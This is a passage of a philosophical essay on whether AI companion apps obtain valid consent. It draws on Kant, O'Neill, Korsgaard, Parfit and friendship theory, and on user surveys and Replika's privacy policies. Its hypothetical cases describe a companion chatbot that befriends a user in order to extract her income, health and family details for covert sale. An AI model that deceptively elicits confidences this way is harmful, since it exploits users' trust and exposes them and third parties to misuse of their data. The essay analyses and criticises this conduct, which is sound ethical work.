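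The company could answer that adults are free to take risks, and that Mara took one by not reading. This has some force if she knew roughly what the risk was. A patient who tells the surgeon to skip the explanation knows operations can go wrong. But many chatbot users don't feel they know even the general terms. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, in *From Awareness to Practice* (2026), surveyed 267 people in the United States who had used chatbots. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), respondents averaged 2.38 on whether they reviewed a chatbot's policy or terms, and 2.30 on whether they felt well informed about data handling before they started. The researchers recruited through social media and acquaintances, and their sample was younger and better educated than the country, so the averages may not hold for everyone.

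Participants also had little confidence that chatbots handled their data responsibly, with an average of 1.98. This general distrust is no more specific than the common knowledge that apps collect data, so it would not support a company's claim that these users knew what they were agreeing to.

On Dougherty's account, the notice in case B makes little difference. If the sale is a deal breaker and Mara doesn't know about it, she hasn't consented to it. On Bromwich and Millum's account, the company's intention matters. It would have met its duty to disclose if it made a real effort to tell her, even if she didn't listen, but if it put the notice where it expected nobody to look, it was still controlling the information she had when she decided.

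In *The Governance of Intimacy*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed the policies and terms of six romantic companion services, three Western and three Chinese. Several of the companies treated continued use as consent to new terms. Under the terms for Ani, a companion offered through the chatbot Grok, changing the date at the top of the document counted as notice for users worldwide. Only three of the six services let users refuse to have their conversations used to train models, and one of those required users to write in. The documents dated from 2023 to December 2025, so some may have changed.

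Continued use is poor evidence of consent in general, and especially poor when the user is attached to a conversational agent. A shopper who dislikes a store's new terms can go to another store, but a user who has talked to the same companion for a year can refuse new terms only by giving it up. If the company encouraged her attachment, it can't take her staying as a sign that she approves of the terms.

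### Replika's policy in 2024 and now

The history of Replika's policy shows how heavily companies rely on this kind of consent. Piispanen, Myllyviita and colleagues (2024), in *Smoke Screens and Scapegoats*, read Replika's documents closely and compared them with press reports. The company recorded everything users wrote, including facts about their health, religion and sexuality. It told anyone who objected to its use of sensitive information, "please do not provide it". Mozilla Foundation's *Replika* quotes an earlier clause that treated providing such information as consent to its use. The policy set no definite limit on how long the company kept data. One of the researchers asked for a copy of his data on 28 March and still had not received it on 10 August. Even then, the company excluded the content of conversations from marketing and advertising.

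Replika's current *Privacy Policy* is more specific. While an account is open, the company keeps text messages for 24 months and photos, videos and voice messages for 12 months, except for media that users save. It shares conversations with outside AI firms that generate the replies, but says its contracts forbid those firms to train their own models on the text. It also repeats its promise never to use conversations for advertising. If the company keeps these promises, Replika is not an example of case B, because it does not secretly sell what users confide.

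The company still obtains consent in an odd way. It tells users not to mention their health, beliefs or sex lives, then concedes that conversations with a companion may lead them to do so. Under its policy, users who keep providing such facts after the notice give "explicit consent" where the law requires it. Its website may also ask new users about their relationships and what has been on their minds lately, which is hard to discuss for long without mentioning the subjects they were told to avoid. Someone who writes that she is too depressed to get up wants a reply, and she has presumably agreed to whatever use of her message is needed to produce one. That may be enough, since the company says it uses sensitive messages only to generate replies and run the app, but it would not be enough for selling them.

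People who read only Replika's app store listing could have been misled even about this. In April 2026 the listing described conversations as "not shared with any third parties", which contradicts sending them to outside AI firms.

The company also treats a visitor's silence differently depending on where she is. According to Replika's *Cookie Policy*, advertising trackers, which record visits and purchases but not conversations, run in Europe and Brazil only if a visitor agrees. In the United States they run unless she opts out. If a woman in Lyon and a woman in Ohio both do nothing, only the woman in Ohio is tracked, though neither has given permission, whatever the law in each place allows. Opting out would let her stop the tracking, but it would already have started without her consent.

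### The setting in which someone confides

A company could argue that it never needed Mara's consent to sell what she told it. A neighbour who hears that she has changed jobs is free to repeat the news without asking her. People's rights over facts they have told someone do seem weaker than their rights over their bodies or homes.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information is subject to the norms of the setting in which someone gave it, and that privacy consists in keeping to those norms. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu et al., 2025) lists five things that determine whether a flow of information is appropriate: the kind of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the terms on which it passes (the "transmission principle"). If a patient tells her doctor about her drinking, the doctor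 may tell a liver specialist, but telling the patient's employer the same thing would break the norms of medicine, even though the patient disclosed it willingly.

According to the theory, Mara is wronged in case B even though she formally consented. She mentioned her salary in a conversation the company had designed to feel like talking with a friend, and friends don't pass on such things for money. A sentence in a policy she never read did not change the norms she was relying on. But consent can be one of the terms on which information may be shared. In case C, where Sam explains each use and Mara agrees, she has much less to complain about under the theory. The theory shows why formal consent isn't enough, but it doesn't show that she would still be wronged if her consent were valid.

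A more serious difficulty is that norms for companion apps are unsettled and might come to permit such sales. A defender of the theory can reply that a norm deserves respect for what it protects, and that people would lose the benefit of confiding if everything they confided were for sale. The reply is plausible, but it rests the argument on the value of confiding, with custom as only a guide to that value.

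Tran and colleagues tested the theory on 300 American users of ChatGPT. Of these, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than for email but a smaller one than for phone calls. On average, they doubted that their chats would stay private. Even so, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances.

Each person then judged 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers varied the recipient, the purpose, the subject of the conversations and the safeguards, and asked how appropriate the sharing was on a scale from 0 to 100. Neither the recipient nor the purpose had a detectable effect, although contextual integrity suggests that people would mind a hospital less than an insurance company, or medical purposes less than advertising. Ratings were about four points lower when nobody had told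 the users about the collection than when someone had asked them in advance. Telling users without asking them received about the same ratings as asking. Even when someone had asked first, made the conversations anonymous and removed identifying details, the estimated rating was only about 41, below the neutral point of 50.

This counts against contextual integrity as a description of what these users think. They seem to object to any sharing of their chats, whoever receives them. However, people use ChatGPT for recipes, tax questions and grief, so it may not belong to a single setting whose norms they could apply. A companion that behaves like a friend might bring clearer expectations. Participants may also have stopped noticing details after reading so many similar paragraphs, but none of this supports a company's claim that its users don't mind.

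### What Mara says about her sister

Contextual integrity distinguishes the person who sends information from the person it is about. When Mara tells Sam that her sister is ill, the sister has had no dealings with the company. Mara can't consent for her, however well Sam explains the trade. Case C is therefore more objectionable than it looks if the company also sells what users say about their families.

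Replika deals with the problem by forbidding users to share other people's personal data. If they do, its policy makes them "solely responsible" for ensuring that those people receive notice of it. Hardly anyone could follow this rule for a week while confiding in a friend. Mara, for example, would have to send her sister the privacy policy before complaining about her. The rule lets the company blame its users but gives the sister no control over what happens to information about her.

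Sam can still remember the sister in order to ask how she is. The sister probably expects Mara to talk about her to friends, and may be glad that someone asks, so this use is close to what she expects. Selling the fact departs from that expectation, and the company has a duty to the sister herself not to sell it.

### Children, distress and long acquaintance

A child can agree to play a game with a chatbot but not to a trade in facts about her health, because agreeing to the trade requires some grasp of who might want those facts years later and why. Piispanen and colleagues report that Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika in 2023, partly because it saw no clear legal basis for processing children's data. Replika now requires users to be adults and may check their ages. If a twelve-year-old gets past the checks with a false date of birth, accepting the policy still doesn't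 give the company her permission, though the company is less to blame if the checks were good.

Adults in distress can usually make their own decisions, but their ability to do so varies from moment to moment. Bromwich and Millum describe a physician whose patient seems confused after a head injury. She has to check that he can make the decision before relying on his agreement to a risky treatment. The principle is that anyone with reason to suspect that consent is invalid should find out before acting on it. Replika says it uses automated systems to detect messages suggesting a crisis, so that it can show users where to get help. A company that can do this can also stop its agent from asking for permissions until the crisis has passed. If the company in case C times its health questions to Mara's grief, it is asking when it has the most reason to doubt her consent.

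Consent can also weaken gradually. *The Governance of Intimacy* cites research in which people cared less about privacy and disclosed more as they grew attached to an AI partner, and some told it more than they would tell a human partner. Mara may have expected to chat about films when she accepted the terms, but a year later she is telling Sam about her marriage.

This isn't necessarily a fault, since people deliberately tell old friends more than new ones. But a friend earns that trust by keeping earlier confidences. Mara's trust grows because Sam is kind and remembers things, which gives her no evidence of what the company has been doing with the record. Her first acceptance still holds, but only for the uses she could foresee at the time. If the company wants to use what she says now for another purpose, it should ask her again, at a time when she can refuse without losing Sam.

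### Whether users would have agreed

The company in case A might say that asking would have been a formality, because Mara would have agreed. Doctors reason similarly when they treat an unconscious patient, but only because the patient can't answer, whereas the company talks to Mara every night and could have asked her.

The claim matters most on the accounts that depend on deal breakers. If Mara would have confided in Sam knowing about the sale, the company did not hide a deal breaker from her, and her permission to store her answers is still valid despite the deceit. It doesn't follow that she permitted the sale. Manson gives the example of a woman who leaves her room-mate a note offering the use of her canoe. If somebody else takes it, he does so without her consent. It is natural to add that this is true even if she would gladly have lent it to him, though his offence may be small. It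 also wouldn't help the company if Mara later learned of the sale and didn't mind. Bromwich and Millum argue that later approval can't make earlier consent valid, because it doesn't change how the person reached her decision.

It is also far from clear that most users would agree. Tran and colleagues asked people how willing they would be to let various services use their chat history to improve. For product recommendations, the average was 46.9 out of 100, slightly below neutral, and the answers varied widely. People were more willing to let a chatbot use the history to personalise its own replies (62.9), and very unwilling to give it access to their email for the same benefit (16.6). Someone's willingness to be remembered is therefore weak evidence that she would accept a sale. A company that acted on these averages would also override everyone who would have refused. It could ask users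 instead, as the company in case C does.

The police in case D can't ask Mara for consent, because asking her would end the inquiry. That makes them look more like the doctors, but the doctors act for the patient's benefit, and the police may be gathering evidence against Mara. If they have a defence, it must be that they may act without her consent. Kantians would add that she could not have consented even if she had wanted to, because the deception works only while she is unaware of it.

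## Using a person merely as a means

The idea that Mara could not have agreed to the police's plan, even if she had wanted to, goes back to Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity, which requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Kant used "humanity" to mean the capacity to choose ends by reasoning. A user who complains that a companion app was just using her makes roughly Kant's objection, but philosophers disagree about what counts as using someone merely as a means.

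The word "merely" matters because people often use one another without doing wrong. O'Neill (2004), in *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief*, gives the example of cashing a cheque. The customer uses the bank teller to get money, and the teller uses the customer to earn a living. Each knows what the other is doing and agrees to it, so neither uses the other merely as a means.

Using someone also takes more than benefiting from her. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, a runner who passes a stranger and enjoys her singing does not use her. The philosopher Samuel Kerstein proposes that we use a person when we intentionally do something to or with her for the sake of an end, and intend her presence or participation to help achieve it. The encyclopedia leaves open whether a company uses people when it uses information derived from them, such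 as their activity on social media. Case A is easier to classify as use, because the company has Sam ask the questions and needs Mara to answer them. A firm that later buys her file does nothing with Mara herself, so it is less clear that the firm uses her.

Kant's formula is a test of intentions, but O'Neill argues that it extends to corporations and governments because they have procedures for making decisions. We can therefore ask what the company is doing to Mara through Sam without deciding whether Sam has intentions of its own.

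### Plans that depend on ignorance

Kant's example is a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't mean to keep. Kant says the lender "cannot possibly agree" to this treatment. That is puzzling at first, since a generous lender might have given the man the money if he had asked.

Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, explains that agreement is impossible because a person can agree to something only if she knows what is going on and has some power over it. If the lender sees through the lie and hands over the money anyway, she is making a gift rather than accepting a false promise. Deceit is the central example of using someone merely as a means because the victim would have to know about the deceit to agree to it, and once she knew, it would no longer deceive her.

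If Mara learned what Sam's questions were for and went on answering, she would be trading with the company, much as she does in case C. She can agree to that trade, but not to answering in the false belief that Sam is asking for her sake. On Korsgaard's view, it makes no difference whether she would have been willing to answer had she known, just as a thief who steals a present its owner was about to give him still uses the owner merely as a means.

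Korsgaard describes a deceiver as operating someone's reason like a machine and looking for the right lever to pull. A company that tests several versions of Sam to find which one gets the most answers about income does this almost literally. But the standard is demanding. Kant, as Korsgaard reads him, objects to any attempt to control people's reactions except by appealing to their reason, and this includes embellishing a story to get the response one wants, which most people regularly do with their friends.

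On O'Neill's similar test, a person uses someone merely as a means by involving them in a scheme "to which they could not in principle consent". *Between Consenting Adults* (2006), a summary of O'Neill's essay of the same title, reports that she rejects the popular idea that respecting people means having a warm manner. A brisk salesperson may treat people perfectly well, and a charming seducer may treat them badly. If she is right, Sam's kindness does not count in the company's favour.

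Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, objects that a person's inability to consent can be a technicality. In his example, a man asks a friend whether Grey committed a murder. If the man learned the truth, he could not hide it, and Grey would kill him too. The friend lies and saves his life. The man could not have agreed to the lie without spoiling it, but he would have had every reason to agree if he could then have erased his memory of agreeing. Parfit therefore asks whether a person who knew all the relevant facts would have sufficient reasons to consent.

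The result of this test depends on what the deceit does to the person as well as how it works. Mara might have sufficient reason to let a company sell data about her taste in films in return for a free service, but she would hardly have sufficient reason to let it sell strangers a history of her illnesses. Parfit also says that people could seldom rationally agree in advance to some acts, above all sex, being done without their consent at the time. Confiding may be another such act, since much of its point is that the speaker chooses who hears.

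### Whether Mara could share the company's end

Kant also says that the lender cannot "contain the end" of the false promise, which seems to mean that she cannot share the borrower's aim. On Korsgaard's reading, she cannot share it because he gives her no chance to choose whether to contribute to it. Kerstein tests this reading with a case in which young men lost on a mountain secretly follow an experienced hiker down because they are embarrassed to ask for help. They have kept him from choosing whether to guide them, but they hardly seem to have wronged him.

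The philosopher Lina Papadaki suggests that the young men would use the hiker merely as a means only if he had a right to make that choice. This gives the correct answer about the mountain, but it makes the test depend on what rights the person has. To apply it to Mara, we first have to decide whether she has a right to choose who learns her income. The cases also differ in that the hiker would have taken the same path if nobody had followed him, whereas Sam's questions change what Mara says.

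On another reading, a person can't share an end if pursuing it would defeat something else she is trying to do and won't give up. A lender who needs her money back for the rent can't rationally aim at never getting it back. The test applies to the immediate end. The company may say that selling answers keeps Sam running, which Mara wants too, but its immediate end is to get a record it can sell. Mara can't rationally share that end if she is trying to keep an illness from her employer, but she can if she doesn't care who knows. The company would therefore use some of its users merely as means and not others. The test also gives a strange result in sport, because a tennis player who is determined to win can't share her opponent's end of beating her, even when both play fairly.

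According to a review of Kerstein's *How to Treat Persons* (2013) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kerstein finds fault with both the consent test and the shared-ends test. He also departs from Kant by holding that other moral considerations can sometimes outweigh the wrong of using a person merely as a means. He discusses a case close to Mara's, in which patients donate tissue for medical research and someone then uses it for a purpose they did not intend. Mara likewise gave her answers for the sake of a conversation.

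### What the deployer would have done

Other accounts focus less on the person used than on the person using her. In *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, Kleingeld (2020) imagines a dictator who forces members of a persecuted group into dangerous medical experiments. One victim believes the results will benefit humanity and genuinely consents, but the dictator would have gone ahead anyway. It would be odd to say that she uses every victim except him merely as a means. Kleingeld concludes that people must, as a matter of moral principle, make their use of others conditional on genuine consent.

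The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this account condemns a doctor who tries an experimental treatment on an unconscious patient because nothing else could save his life. The objection is serious for the general account, but it does not help a company that could have asked its users for consent.

The philosopher Robert Audi distinguishes treating someone solely as a means from treating him merely as one. *Means, Ends, and Persons*, Walden's review of Audi's book, illustrates the difference with a passenger who thinks of the bus driver only as a way to get to work. If the driver clutched his chest and gasped, the passenger would want to help, so he was not treating the driver merely as a means. On Audi's definition, someone who treats another person merely as a means acts for instrumental reasons, cares about nothing else in what he is doing, and is disposed not to start caring.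 Audi's example is a man who dresses another's wound to win his trust and defraud him later, and Sam's sympathy in case A has much the same function.

Since a company has no feelings, its concern for a user has to be judged by its policies. If it would stop Sam's questions when Mara was in despair, even though it could still sell her answers, it shows some concern for her, and Audi's definition may not apply. The encyclopedia treats this kind of result as a departure from Kant. A swindler who would spare a lender if the loss would bankrupt her also has some concern for her, but Kant would still say that he uses her merely as a means.

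### The tests applied to the four cases

The table shows whether the deployer uses Mara merely as a means according to four of the tests.

| Test | A: hidden sale | B: buried notice | C: open trade | D: investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could she consent to the plan? (O'Neill, Korsgaard) | Yes, merely as a means | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Could she rationally share the immediate end? | Depends on her other aims | Depends on her other aims | No, if she agrees to the sale knowingly | Yes, if she has something to hide |
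| Does the deployer require genuine consent on principle? (Kleingeld) | Yes, merely as a means | Yes, if a click is enough for the company | Only if it asks for some other reason | Yes |
| Does the deployer care about anything besides her usefulness? (Audi) | Depends on the deployer | Depends on the deployer | Depends on the deployer | Depends on the deployer |

In case B, the company can say that Mara was able to consent, because the policy disclosed the sale and she could have read it and stayed away. But Korsgaard's test is whether the plan depends on her ignorance. If users would stop confiding after reading the sentence about the sale, the plan works only because they don't read it, and the notice changes nothing. If they would confide just as much, the plan doesn't depend on their ignorance. The company could find out by showing the sentence to some users at the start of a conversation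 and comparing what they say with what other users say.

The company fares worse under Kleingeld's test. The company requires a click, but not the understanding that would make the click genuine consent. Suppose Mara read the policy and was happy with it. She is then in the position of the dictator's willing victim, because the company would have treated her the same way if she had understood nothing. It sounds harsh to say that the company wronged her, since she got exactly what she agreed to. We might prefer to say that the company has a bad policy towards its users in general but did not wrong her.

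Even case C can fail Kleingeld's test. If Sam explains each question only because a regulator would otherwise fine the company, the company is not acting on moral principle.

The tests also give different results for case D. The police plan could not work if Mara knew about it, so O'Neill and Korsgaard would say that the police use her merely as a means. Parfit's test is more lenient. He points out that most people would vote for a system that coerces everyone, including themselves, into paying taxes and obeying certain laws. Mara might likewise have sufficient reason to accept a rule that lets the police deceive suspects, at least if the rule requires the police to have some evidence first.

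Korsgaard does allow lying to a murderer who conceals his purpose and asks where his victim is hiding, because he is trying to use one's honesty as a tool. But this is permission to resist deceit, and Korsgaard says it does not extend to everyone whose purposes we think are bad. Mara has not tried to deceive the police when the inquiry begins.

### Parfit's gangster

Parfit imagines a gangster who regards other people as mere tools and would hurt them whenever it benefited him. When he buys a cup of coffee, he sees the seller as he would a vending machine, and he would rob her if it were worth the trouble. But he pays her, and in doing so he does nothing wrong. If he treats the seller merely as a means, then treating someone merely as a means is not always wrong.

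Parfit also rejects a narrower principle that forbids only *harming* people in a way that treats them merely as means. Suppose the gangster can save his child's life only by bruising a stranger's leg without her consent. He still regards her as a tool, but anyone else could justifiably do the same, so it is hard to see why he may not. Parfit concludes that the principle should apply only to attitudes. He would judge acts that harm someone without her consent by whether the harm is necessary for a good aim and proportionate to it.

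He also notes that we might treat someone well "with the sole aim of discovering her weaknesses". That comes close to describing a companion agent with a covert purpose. On his view, the aim shows a bad attitude but does not by itself make the treatment wrong.

O'Neill and Korsgaard can reply that the gangster's purchase passes their tests. The coffee seller knows that he wants coffee, and she can refuse to serve him. She doesn't know what he thinks of her, but his plan to get the coffee doesn't depend on her ignorance. On their view, whether one person uses another merely as a means depends on how they deal with each other, whatever either of them feels. A cynical company in case C could resemble the gangster, since it may care nothing for Mara and still deal with her honestly, while the company in case A is more like a customer who pays with forged notes.

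*Parfit's Mere Means Principles* (2013) suggests another way to separate act from attitude: an act is wrong if it is incompatible with fully appreciating the other person's status as an end. Someone who respected the coffee seller could pay for coffee exactly as the gangster does, so the purchase is fine. A company that respected Mara could probably run case C, but it is much harder to imagine one running case A. As the paper acknowledges, though, people can disagree about what full appreciation requires, and the principle does not settle the disagreement.

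### Whether the charge adds anything to deceit

If the company uses Mara merely as a means because it deceives her, we may wonder whether Kant's phrase adds anything. Walden raises a similar question about Audi's account, which relies on ordinary judgements about callousness and harm to explain why such treatment is wrong. On Melissa Fahmy's definition in *Never Merely as a Means* (2023), a person's consent matters to whether someone uses her merely as a means only if acting without it would violate a duty owed to her. We would then have to know what the company owes Mara before we could say it used her merely as a means, and the phrase would describe our conclusion without supporting it.

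In case A, the complaint of having been used is nearly the same as the complaint of having been deceived. But the Kantian version explains why the complaint belongs to Mara. The company needed her contribution and took away her choice about whether to make it. This explanation doesn't require that she was harmed, the requirement that caused problems for harm-based accounts of deception.

The two charges also don't always apply together. Korsgaard's conditions include power as well as knowledge, so a company could still use people merely as means after they had learned everything. A Character.AI user who reads about the auction is no longer deceived about it, but if she can't withdraw her conversations, she still has no say in what happens to them.

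However, some deceit does not seem to use anyone merely as a means. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man lies to his sister-in-law so that she won't give away his wife's surprise party. He uses her, but she would share his aim. A clinic's friendly agent that secretly watched former patients for signs of relapse might have a similar defence, but only for patients who wanted to be monitored. The company in case A wants Mara's answers for its own profit, so it has no such defence unless she shares that aim.

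### A user who benefits and never finds out

Suppose that in case A everything goes well for Mara. She sleeps better after talking to Sam and starts seeing her friends again. The company sells her answers to a buyer, who uses them once in a statistical model and deletes them. Nobody contacts her as a result, and she never learns of the sale.

O'Neill's Kantian would say that the company still wronged the user, because deception wrongs the particular people deceived and a good outcome doesn't change how the company obtained the answers. O'Neill likewise holds that when colonial traders "purchased" land from people who did not understand the transaction, the purchases were unjust whether or not the country later gained.

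Korsgaard describes a philanthropist who pretends to be taking a survey so that he can find suitable people to give money to. His purpose is kind, but Korsgaard still calls his method underhanded, particularly if he uses it because he assumes that people would lie to him if he asked openly. The company's method is harder to defend, because its questions were not meant to help Mara.

A consequentialist can reply that it is hard to see how the truth would have helped Mara. It might have made her guarded with Sam, and she might have stayed lonely. As O'Neill describes the utilitarian view, using someone as a mere means is acceptable if it produces a happier result than any alternative, once we count the misery it causes. In this story it causes none. A consequentialist could still criticise the company for taking a risk with her information, since it could not have known that things would turn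 out well. Some also hold that being deceived makes a person's life go worse even if they never notice. They would say that the company harmed Mara and that the story leaves this harm out.

How often real users benefit as Mara does depends partly on whether companion agents relieve loneliness, and the research described earlier is mixed. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, accept that companions may help with loneliness and isolation, citing a 2021 study of people's relationships with chatbots. That study describes how users moved from scepticism to deep attachment, but this account doesn't show how lonely they would have been without the chatbots.

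Better evidence of this kind would not settle the matter even for a consequentialist, because it would compare people who have a companion with people who don't. Mara's benefits come from talking to Sam, and she could have had them in case C without the deceit. To defend the company, a consequentialist would have to show that the hidden sale made things better, perhaps because the company could not have kept Sam running without it. If that were true, the consequentialist should accept the sale. A Kantian would not, although someone who agreed with Kerstein that the wrong can be outweighed might hesitate to reject it if enough people depended on Sam.

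### Whether users offend their own dignity

Van der Rijt and colleagues raise a different objection, about what users do to themselves. They rely on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea that dignity involves a standing to make claims on other people. If a stranger is treading on your foot, you can demand that he move without having to persuade him that the world would be better if he did. By demanding this, you also treat him as someone who can understand a demand and make demands of his own, so this kind of respect has to be mutual.

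Van der Rijt and colleagues argue that chatbots cannot return a user's recognition, because they lack moral agency. A user who treats a chatbot as an equal therefore, they think, gives it authority over her while gaining none over it, and so lowers herself. They compare her to the Roman senators in the legend of Caligula's horse Incitatus, which the emperor wanted to make consul. Having to heed the horse's "advice" would have degraded the senators, since the horse could not recognise them in return.

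Asking a chatbot for a weather forecast is harmless on this account. Complaining to one or taking its advice is more troubling, and companionship is the worst case because users exchange affection and trust with the chatbot. The objection holds even if the chatbot relieves loneliness, because putting one's interests above one's dignity is a standard example of failing to respect oneself.

This places the fault in the user's conduct, though van der Rijt and colleagues also criticise designers for inviting that conduct. The objection applies to case C as much as to case A, and would apply even if a charity ran Sam and sold none of the conversations. It would not apply to a user who treated Sam as a search engine, even if the company secretly sold everything she typed.

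The argument depends on whether being friendly to a program grants it authority. People talk to dogs and to their parents' graves without granting either authority. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that many users are probably engaged in make-believe, but reply that companies don't always present companions as make-believe and that even knowing users can slip into the illusion. That may be true of some users. Danaher thinks consistent behaviour can warrant treating a robot's affection as real, so he would question whether it is an illusion.

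In the story of the horse, Caligula humiliated the senators, and it would be strange to put most of the blame on them for going along. If Mara does lower herself by confiding in Sam, the company that designed Sam to be confided in is partly responsible. Her lapse would not give the company a right to her answers either, just as a man who flatters a swindler does not give the swindler permission to empty his bank account.

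## Using friendship as an instrument

Kant's formula protects Mara as it protects a bank teller, and a customer can satisfy it without caring about the teller. People expect more from their friends. If a woman learned that a friend of ten years had come to dinner only for the food, she would have reason to be hurt, even if he had never lied to her and always helped with the dishes. So one principle is that nobody should treat a friend merely as a means, which requires more than consent and fair dealing.

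A different principle is that nobody should treat friendship itself merely as a means. Suppose a burglar invents a pen friend called Paul and writes to a lonely man under that name to find out when the man's house will be empty. Paul doesn't exist, so he can't betray anyone, and the burglar was never the man's friend. Still, the burglar has misused friendship by exploiting the man's trust and affection to rob him. People also use friendships innocently, as when they ask an old friend for a reference. But they normally accept that they owe something in return, whereas the burglar gives the signs of friendship without accepting any of its obligations.

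The company in case A is not Mara's friend, and many philosophers think Sam can't be one either. If they are right, Mara can appeal only to the principle about friendship itself. But friendship isn't a person, so nobody owes it duties, and a defender of the principle has to explain how misusing friendship wrongs *Mara*.

### Useful friends and irreplaceable ones

Aristotle distinguished friendships based on usefulness, on pleasure and on good character (the last is usually called virtue friendship). Cometta (2023), in *Digital Capitalism and Friendship*, describes the first two kinds as centred on self-interest and therefore fragile, lasting only as long as the usefulness or pleasure does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* points out that friendship seems to require caring about someone for her own sake, which is hard to combine with caring about her only because she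 is useful. Badhwar (2016), in *On Friendship*, a review of a book by Alexander Nehamas, reports Nehamas's view that such relationships are not friendships in the modern sense at all.

Relationships based on usefulness can be decent when both people know what they are. Two shopkeepers who send each other customers have nothing to complain about. Mara and the company don't have even this shared understanding, because she wants companionship and the company wants her answers but lets her think otherwise. Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that if someone values us for our usefulness but pretends to love us for our character, we have more reason to complain about him than about a counterfeiter, because friendship is worth more than money.

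The reviewer, the philosopher Neera Badhwar, contrasts two kinds of love in *Friends as ends in themselves* (Badhwar, 1987): "end love", which values a friend for who she is, and "means love", which values her for what she provides. Enjoying a friend's company doesn't make the love instrumental, because the enjoyment is part of loving her and not a separate goal. In *Why It Is Wrong to Be Always Guided by the Best*, published later under the name Kapur (1991), she argues that nobody can replace an end friend, since nobody else has her character and way of seeing things, whereas a more efficient means can always replace a means friend. By this test Mara is a means for the company, because another user with the same income and illnesses would do just as well.

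Some motives for seeking a relationship make that relationship impossible. In *La schizophrénie des théories éthiques contemporaines*, the French translation of a well-known 1976 paper, Stocker (2008) imagines an egoist who cares only about his own pleasure and knows that love and friendship are among the greatest pleasures. He can find a woman to talk to, eat with and take to films. But as long as he does it all for his own pleasure, he doesn't love her, because loving someone means caring about her for her own sake.

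Stocker considers whether the egoist could escape this problem by forgetting his egoism and coming to care about people, with a mental alarm clock that occasionally reminds him to check whether he is getting enough pleasure. Stocker thinks this might be possible but would make for a divided and unsatisfying life. A company could easily do the same by instructing Sam simply to be a good friend and having an analyst check each month whether Sam's users were still revealing enough to be worth the cost.

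Kapur would deny that this produces end friendship. She discusses consequentialists who seldom think about results when they are with friends, but would give up a friendship if it stopped serving the general good. She argues that this commitment is logically inconsistent with valuing a friend as an end, even if it hardly ever affects what they do. The company's commitment to Sam's friendliness is conditional in the same way, but on revenue instead of the general good.

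That standard is so high that failing to meet it doesn't show that the company wrongs anyone. A company that charged Mara a plain subscription and sold her nothing else would also stop running Sam if it lost money, and most of the people she meets don't value her as an end friend either. A bad motive can also disappoint someone without wronging him. In Stocker's best-known example, a patient recovering from a long illness thanks Smith for crossing the city to cheer him up, then gradually realises that Smith came only out of duty. The patient has lost something, but Smith told him the truth and did him good. Smith would have wronged the patient if he had come to gather information about the patient's business for a competitor and had accepted the patient's thanks.

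Stocker's egoist also differs from the company because his motive keeps him from having the friendship he wants. The company wants only the things Mara tells a friend, so it needs her to believe in the friendship but doesn't need the friendship to be real. Its motive spoils the relationship for her but doesn't harm the company unless she finds out.

### Whether a program can be a friend

In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) describe friendship as mutual care that both friends recognise and welcome, together with some shared life. They agree with the common objection that software doesn't care about its users, but they also think users can't care about software in the way friendship requires. On their view, caring about something for its own sake makes sense only if it has a good of its own. A camel does, because its heart and lungs work to keep it alive, whether or not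 anybody wants to ride it. Things can be good or bad for a car too, but only because people want to use it. Lott and Hasselberger think chatbots are like cars in this respect. If they are right, Mara can't be a friend to Sam, however fond of it she is.

Some people will reject the comparison because they think future programs, or even present ones, could have interests of their own. *The Illusion of Friendship* (Islam, 2026) makes a different argument against counting programs as friends, which is that they lack consciousness, intention and accountability. But it also explains why people might think otherwise. Epicurus valued friends for making life less frightening, and Confucian ethics judges goodwill by steady conduct because nobody can see another's intentions. A patient chatbot can appear to meet both standards.

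Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, think that people can probably have friendships with AI already, and cite users who have paid for the same companion for years. They define friendship as a relationship in which a clear majority of the interactions are rewarding and each party has positive intentions toward the other. They think philosophers have paid too much attention to Aristotle's virtue friendship, which would imply that two children who love playing together are not really friends. Their definition doesn't require feelings. People with depersonalisation disorder may feel nothing for their friends but still understand the value of the friendship and act to keep it. A program could likewise have positive intentions if its makers gave it the user's wellbeing as a goal.

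They add that we could be more certain of a program's good intentions than of a person's, because its makers can leave out bad ones. This may reassure the makers, but Mara can't inspect Sam's instructions. She has to trust what the company says about them, and the company has a reason to mislead her.

Munn and Weijers also consider a con artist who befriends someone over a long period to exploit them. They say this isn't true friendship, even if the con artist feels bad about the plan, because he lacks the required intentions. Sam fails the same test in case A if its instructions to collect facts for sale count as intentions. So the critics and these defenders of AI friendship should agree that Sam is not Mara's friend in case A, though they disagree about whether a more honest program could be.

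If hidden exploitation prevents a friendship from existing, there is no friendship to betray, so Danaher's charge of betrayal may not fit what happened to Mara. But we wouldn't accept this as a defence of the con artist, because his victim's complaint is that the con artist gave him good reason to think they were friends when they were not.

On Munn and Weijers' account, a company could also exploit a real friendship between a user and a program. Suppose Sam's only goal is Mara's wellbeing, while a separate program searches their transcripts for facts to sell. Sam might then be her friend, and the company would be like a landlord who bugs his tenants' kitchen. Mara would have much the same grievance as if Sam had a covert purpose, though the sale would not be one because it wouldn't shape the conversation.

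### Trust that the company invited

Mara's trust is real whether or not Sam is a friend. The philosopher Laurence Thomas thinks friends become close by telling each other things they would tell nobody else. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, confiding in this way makes each friend vulnerable and acknowledges the other's goodwill, which creates a bond of trust. With Sam, only Mara is vulnerable. Sam loses nothing by "confiding" that it had a bad day, but if Mara mentions an illness, someone could later use that fact to refuse her a job, whatever Sam is.

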